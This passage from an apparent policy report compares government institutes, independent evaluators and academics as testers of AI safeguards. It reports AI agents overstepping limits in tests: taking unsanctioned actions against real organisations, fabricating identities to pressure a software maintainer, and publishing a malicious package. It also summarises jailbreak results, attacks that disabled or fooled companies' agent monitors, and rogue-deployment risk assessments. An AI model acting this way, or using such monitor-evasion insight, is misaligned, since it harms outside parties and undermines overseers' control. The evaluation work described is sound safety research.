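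AISI also had two jobs in this work, which it describes as informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their security. The second gives companies a reason to give it access to their systems, and their customers benefit from the repairs. But an institute that has spent months helping to improve a safeguard is partly assessing its own advice when it says that the safeguard got better.

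### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, AISI published results across companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would make two leading systems, released six months apart, answer requests related to biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other.

The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the experts had to find a new one for the seven-hour attack. Without the published weakness, they might have needed hours to break the weaker system too. But real attackers can also look up published weaknesses, so ten minutes may be a fair measure of how little protection it offered.

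A single test of each system can't establish a general trend, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI is more careful, and it found much less progress in areas other than biological misuse, which is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

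AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Jailbroken systems reliably gave forbidden information, and their answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The main benefit of a better safeguard was therefore the extra time and skill an attacker needed. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, but the seven-hour figure doesn't measure that. An answer to a harmful request also doesn't prove that a novice could use the information.

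Protection was very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to break others. The same system was often much easier to attack on topics outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can easily remove its refusals and turn off its filters.

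More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks either. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan AI. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort companies put into them.

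That conclusion would be more useful if the public could see which companies had made the effort. But the report doesn't name the two systems in its fortyfold comparison, and AISI says that it doesn't aim to compare specific models or developers. A hospital choosing between AI products can learn from the report that some are badly protected, but not which ones. Anonymity may be one condition of AISI's access, since a company can decline to send its next model. AISI does name models in other publications, including its evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

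### Newer results, and what they leave out

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a system is therefore a less reliable measure of its safety, because an attacker with similar software might need much less human effort.

AISI has begun to test safety measures that customers never see. In July it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors.

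In October, AISI reported on pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material before a model learns from it. AISI found that the filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable" when someone trained the model further. This is direct evidence about a change to training, which outsiders rarely get to test. The evidence comes from specialised biology models, so it may not carry over to general-purpose ones.

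Much of AISI's other work consists of hazard tests. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The result is important evidence about the model's tendencies and might reveal a failure of its training, but it can't show how much any particular safety measure helped.

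International guidance has the same emphasis. The network of government institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document leaves out safeguard testing, so the members have agreed on a method for measuring dangerous abilities but not yet on one for measuring protection against them.

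A separate essay from Singapore's institute comes closer, because it discusses how to test a whole AI system, not only the model. Many safeguards are in the surrounding system, so testing the model alone would miss them. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a result will inform. That advice favours effectiveness tests when a company already knows its model is dangerous and must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

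### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the person in charge to accept the code, but that person refused. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

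Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos runs and 1 of 35 Sol runs. These figures can't give a reliable rate for either model because the runs weren't independent. Agents in some runs found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The filters were also off in every run, so nobody can tell from this test whether they would have stopped the attacks.

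The incident is mixed evidence of AISI's competence. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also set up some tasks wrongly, which led agents to conclude they couldn't succeed without exceeding their instructions.

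The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI says such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The institute was in effect relying on one of the developers' safety measures to contain its experiment, and in some runs that measure failed.

A smaller incident had already occurred in April, when AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite its initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. Secure facilities are one of the main arguments for government testing, but these episodes suggest that government-run testing isn't necessarily secure.

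AISI did better on candour. It named both models, counted the actions, described its own mistakes and said it intended METR to carry out an independent review. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its report that month. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered it, and other outlets also reported on it. AISI might not have been able to keep the incident quiet for long, since some of the activity took place in public on the software site GitHub, where outsiders had already become suspicious. Even so, AISI disclosed much more than acknowledging the incident required.

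AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. If companies respond by granting fewer such requests, future hazard tests may be safer but less informative.

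### Access by invitation

AISI cannot make a company submit a model for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but argue that its dependence on developers' goodwill now threatens this work.

The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share newer models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior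 US official called this the government's policy for every new frontier model.

The break was only partial. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

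A company or a foreign government can end AISI's access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. AISI is also less independent because it needs companies to keep sending it models. CAISI works under voluntary agreements too, although American companies may find it harder to refuse their own government.

### The EU's power to insist

The European Commission can evaluate some AI models without an invitation from the companies that make them. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents and, if they don't establish whether a company complies, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

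The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to add protections, or to restrict or withdraw a model. AISI and CAISI can recommend these steps to a developer but can't order them under their testing agreements.

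The Commission could use this power to test whether a company's safety measures reduce risk, because the company's duty to reduce risk gives the Commission grounds to check. But the Act doesn't specifically entitle the Commission to a version of the model without safeguards, and the Commission might have to argue that "other technical means" includes one. The Commission would also need a red team at least as good as AISI's, since legal access to a system doesn't help an evaluator who can't find its weaknesses. It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power to test a safety measure yet.

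## The case for independent evaluators and auditors

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and many would probably come from organisations outside both government and the developers. These organisations have no model to sell or national industry to promote. Some have persuaded developers to show them confidential material and then publicly criticised what they saw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this repeatedly, so its record is a good guide to what independent evaluators can find out.

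### A proposal for auditing whole companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which private auditors, some commercial and some nonprofit, would get secure access to a developer's non-public information. The auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. They also don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary skill, staff and speed.

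The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a test of one part can mislead. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm every time an AI agent misbehaves doesn't help if nobody reads the alarms. Each audit conclusion would list the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse if the company changed its systems so much that those assumptions were no longer true.

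Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. They call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

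At the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of staged attacks by AI agents. An auditor at AAL-1 might check the calculation and try a few attacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs and interview the staff who receive the alarms. The auditor could be confident that the company hadn't hidden a second set of results only at AAL-4.

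A high assurance level doesn't mean that a safety measure works. An auditor could be certain that a company follows its monitoring policy even if the policy catches very little. The auditor would have to run an effectiveness test to find out whether the policy catches anything, and Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment of mitigations is comparatively rare.

Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research, the certification company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They have relevant experience, but also an interest in more audits. The proposal partly addresses this with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American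 companies' accounts.

### Five reviews of one company's arguments

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of taking harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as the models hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It also argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

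For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique by another of its teams, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and followed up in writing and in interviews. It asked, for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

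METR agreed that the risk was low for all nine pathways. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning, since it thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not be obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer can be right that the risk is low even if the monitoring doesn't work. METR's agreement that the risk is low is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's safety measures work. METR thought that the report's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

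The review process improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original issues. But a report that an evaluator has helped to fix is a poor guide to how well the company argues without outside review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) handled this problem better when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version from 11 February and another of a revised version received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR also used its own measurements of the model.

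METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a different argument, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. There was also a larger gap in Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

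METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It based its agreement on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Outsiders might not hear about automation inside Anthropic, but customers were also using the model and would probably have noticed if it could automate a key field.

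METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR then updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for Anthropic's planned changes to the report, but still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. It was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

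METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR criticized the August report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

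On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access than before. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is close to an outside test of a decision rule. A threshold doesn't protect anyone if the company can cross it without noticing, and METR had enough internal data to question whether that had happened. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its findings. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

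### Checking an argument and building one

An evaluator who reviews a risk report starts from the developer's argument and asks whether the evidence is accurate, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether some missing fact could change the answer. But the developer has already decided which dangers to discuss and which tests to include. The evaluator can ask about omissions, but may never learn that a test with embarrassing results exists. After its 2025 review, METR said its practices at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

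An evaluator who builds an independent case chooses which dangers to examine, collects the evidence and draws their own conclusion. This takes more time and access, but the result doesn't depend on how well the developer argues. For example, in its May review, METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, which it could do only because it had its own evidence.

METR gathered more independent evidence for its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use between 12 August and 29 October, and held about 15 interviews.

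METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

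Staff surveys gave a very different figure. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Both figures can be right, since a researcher may write code 12 times faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish. But a reviewer with only the survey might have greatly overestimated how fast the models were improving.

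In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had "complete independence" to reach them. He also accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore still have to take a lot of METR's reasoning on trust, although METR depended much less on Anthropic's argument than in its earlier reviews.

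### Four companies and the risk of rogue agents

After its first review of Anthropic, METR started planning to extend risk assessment across the industry, as its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes. It did so in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its systems were improving.

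METR combined this with published research, its own tests of internal and public models, and the results of a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report.

The report sorts its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make these highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop them.

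METR examined internal monitoring and security together with the agents' abilities, because a monitor that stops a weak agent may fail against a more capable one. Its conclusion is reassuring mainly because the agents' abilities were still limited. It doesn't include an estimate of how much risk any particular monitor removed, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

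Any company could have withdrawn from the pilot without the public finding out, up until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced this arrangement and some of its later decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These omissions probably didn't change the overall conclusion, but the report doesn't show which company monitors its agents best.

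### Attacking a company's monitors

METR has also tested safety measures more directly. In March 2026, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, since a model has to plan in writing that a monitor can read.

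That inference depends on models not being able to plan an attack without writing it down. METR had raised a related worry in its 2025 review, that Opus 4 might reason instinctively towards bad ends. Disabling a monitor probably takes more planning than a model can do by instinct, so the inference seems reasonable for the models of that time. It will weaken if later models can do more without visible reasoning or learn to write misleading plans.

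In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. A company can use such findings to repair its monitors, as the developers did when AISI attacked their filters. But a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how often a monitor would catch a misbehaving agent.

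### Staff, computing and containment

Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for the 11-week assessment at Anthropic. That is a little over half a year of one person's work on one question at one company. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public auditor would need up to a dozen people per threat. METR also reviews other reports and tests new models before release, and it investigated the Hugging Face attack, so it can't examine every safety measure at every frontier developer.

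Independent evaluators are probably limited less by money than by staff and access to models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But even well-funded evaluators can't quickly find or train people who understand frontier training, can attack a monitor and will turn down a developer's salary. Evaluators also need the companies' models. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text in which companies measure and charge for model use. Free tokens don't help with tests that involve retraining a large model. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment but didn't repeat it.

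Models can also become too capable for an evaluator's methods. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum post, reports that METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own at software tasks. Testing effectiveness may be even harder, since it can require such a measurement both with and without the safety measure.

Evaluators who receive confidential material become targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. Still, before sharing an unreleased model or the weak points of its filters, a developer would reasonably ask how well an organisation of METR's size can protect them.

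Tests of hacking ability can also harm people outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached real companies during tests run by Irregular, a commercial evaluator. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. The tests were set up wrongly, and the incidents dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 systems ran the package.

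Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and didn't show misaligned goals. It later backed away from this position, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's article, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The faulty set-up explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why models with alignment training attacked them, so the incidents were a failure of the test environment and probably of the training too.

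AISI's own models escaped into the real world in the same summer, so commercial evaluators aren't uniquely careless. Both cases show that, besides skilled attackers, an evaluator needs sealed test environments and people who watch the tests as they run. These environments and staff are expensive for a small organisation.

### Nonprofits, specialist firms and consultancies

A nonprofit such as METR can choose questions that no company would pay it to answer, such as whether four rival companies could each lose control of their agents. It can also spend months on research methods and publish them for others to use. But it is small, and its work still depends on companies giving it access.

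Specialist firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan AI sell technical skill. Gray Swan AI, for example, worked with AISI on its public attack competition. These firms can hire more testers as demand grows, and they may see similar weaknesses in several companies' products. They are well suited to attacking filters or network defences. However, a client usually wants a particular system tested, so the firm may have little reason to ask whether the client is testing the right thing.

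Large consultancies and accounting firms have far more staff and long experience of checking records, interviewing managers and following a standard procedure across a big organisation. They could check whether a company applied its release rules, or whether only authorised employees can copy a model. They appear to have much less publicly documented experience of testing frontier models, so they would probably need outside help to judge whether a monitor can be fooled. Without that help, an audit could turn into the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

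Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A consultancy might examine the records of a release decision while a specialist firm tries to get past the filters and a nonprofit assesses the overall argument about risk. One of them would still have to combine the results, because a release can be unsafe even if a filter passes its test and the company followed a rule on paper, as when staff ignored what the monitor reported.

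## The case for academic and policy researchers

METR can't attack a company's monitors without the company's permission, and a commercial firm such as Irregular mostly tests what a client asks it to test. University researchers who train their own model or download a public one don't need anyone's permission. They can pick a safety measure that no company has offered for inspection, build an otherwise identical model without it for comparison, and publish the result without a contract that gives a developer any say.

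Academic and policy researchers often publish their code, and sometimes the models, so another group that doubts a result can repeat the test. Outside groups can't repeat METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because the reviews rely partly on confidential material.

Universities also employ specialists in trial design, who know how easily a bad comparison group or a faulty measurement can spoil a trial. AI companies don't always have enough of this expertise. When Anthropic picked three outside groups to study its usage data in 2026, it chose them partly for "expertise in areas that we lacked", according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

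### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Outsiders can't make two frontier models that differ only in one safety measure, but they can make two small ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for data filtering, which AISI later tested in protein models. They worked at EleutherAI (a nonprofit that builds open models), AISI and the University of Oxford, so a government institute took part but no frontier developer did.

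Their filter first checked documents for keywords linked to dangerous biology. Over 91% of documents contained few or none of these words and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

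The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data for comparison. They trained every model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

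Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the most important test for these models is whether their safeguards survive more training. O'Brien and colleagues next trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out, in 10,000 steps, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. In earlier research, safeguards added after the main training typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on harmless encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

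The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each of their attempts took about 17 hours on two chips. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get good training data, because the biology questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

### Where filtering failed

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when given a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find the information its developer had removed, though a person with a search engine might find it too. Circuit breaking helped with this weakness, but none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further.

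Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anything, while precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

Later evidence only partly fits that explanation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes an image generator that had seen no unsafe images in its main training. In one comparison, 16.6% of its outputs were still unsafe, and the figure rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe data. This result fits, since producing unsafe images is arguably a behaviour. AISI's finding that filtering was "not necessarily durable" in protein models is harder to explain this way, because that filtering targeted scientific material. Filtering may last longer in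 some kinds of model than in others.

O'Brien and colleagues also reported a negative result. They expected teaching a model false biology to protect it better than leaving gaps in its knowledge. It gave no convincing extra protection, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. A developer considering the same method can now avoid the wasted effort.

Some frontier developers had already said that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Developers are much better equipped than universities to run this test, yet in 2025 the more informative public evidence came from the smaller models.

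### Testing other people's defences

A test of a defence is worth more when someone other than its inventor runs it, because the inventor wants the defence to succeed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that inventors of defences against tampering often reported that these survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other people attacked, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

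*TamperBench* is a shared set of tests for such defences, developed by researchers at several universities and the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, including five protected versions of one Llama model, released by their creators. They also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. They compared each protected model with the same model without the defence.

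Most of the defences made little or no difference. One reduced the harm somewhat, but the protected model scored about 18% on a test of general ability, compared with 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. A customer might reject such a model even if the protection were perfect.

The inventors may have been right about their own results, since several had designed their defences for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran a weaker form of tampering and adjusted the settings of two defences to suit it. This helped in some cases, and in one of them the defence prevented most of the harm. But success against a weak attacker doesn't show that a defence would stop a determined one.

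Hossain and colleagues didn't test data filtering, so their work neither confirms nor undermines *Deep Ignorance*. Stephen Casper, who helped lead *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on *TamperBench*. Researchers in a field this small often have to rely on colleagues to check their work, so even those who are independent of AI companies may not be independent of one another.

Some defences make models less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, applied 11 published defences to six open models and counted how often each model failed to refuse a dangerous question. One defence, which rewords the user's request before the model answers it, did worse than no defence on five of the six models and raised Llama's failure rate from 7.5% to 31.5%. Another defence cut the rate on DeepSeek's model from 18% to 7.5% but raised it on Llama to almost 26%. A developer therefore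 can't assume that a defence that worked on someone else's model will work on its own.

The best-performing method has the model examine the request before answering. It reduced the Qwen model's failure rate from 15% to 0.5%. But it also made another model refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that contained alarming words.

Nobody rephrased these questions after a refusal, so the bad results are more informative than the good ones. A defence that fails on a fixed list of questions is unlikely to do better against someone who rephrases them.

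### What researchers can't reach

The six models that Zhang and colleagues tested in July 2026 all dated from 2024 and had at most about 16 billion parameters. Academics usually have only black-box access to the leading commercial models, so they can't switch off a filter to see what it contributed.

Computing power is another constraint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that safety training and data filtering need large computing resources and access to the training process, unlike a filter around a finished model. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations per parameter per token. For one *Deep Ignorance* model, that gives:

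6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, over 400 times as many as it took to train the *Deep Ignorance* models. Those models also couldn't hold a normal conversation, because the researchers didn't train them to follow instructions.

It's hard to know which results carry over to much larger models. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as small ones. That suggests the weakness remains at least up to that size, but they didn't test whether any defence still works there. Filtering might fail for very capable models if they can work out the missing facts from the science they were allowed to learn. O'Brien and colleagues call for research on larger models to settle such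 questions.

Companies could help without giving away their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. If the two models were otherwise the same, the developer could let academics compare them to test the filter's effectiveness.

Publication is also slow. *TamperBench* came out as a preprint in February 2026 and at a conference in August. *Deep Ignorance* came out as a preprint in August 2025, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites it as a 2026 conference paper. Preprints make results available sooner, but before reviewers have checked them. Either way, a company may have replaced the safeguard before anyone outside the company has finished studying it.

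### From safe harbour to invitations

Terms of service can prevent a test that is technically easy. A red team has to ask for things that a company's rules forbid, so a researcher who tests a filter properly can look like a criminal and lose their account. Researchers can mostly avoid this by testing publicly available models, as Zhang and colleagues did to make their experiments easier to repeat. That choice is sensible, but it leaves the products that most people use untested.

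In March 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbour" for this kind of research. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested their systems in good faith and responsibly disclosed what they found. They would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and an independent body would help decide who qualified.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks for particular safeguards. Participants get permission to attack the safeguards and can sometimes earn a lot of money. But the company picks the target and approves the applicants, and OpenAI's 2025 bounties for biological safeguards required a non-disclosure agreement. An academic who wants to choose the question and publish the answer would benefit much more from the promise that Longpre's group asked for than from these programmes.

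### Anthropic opens its usage data

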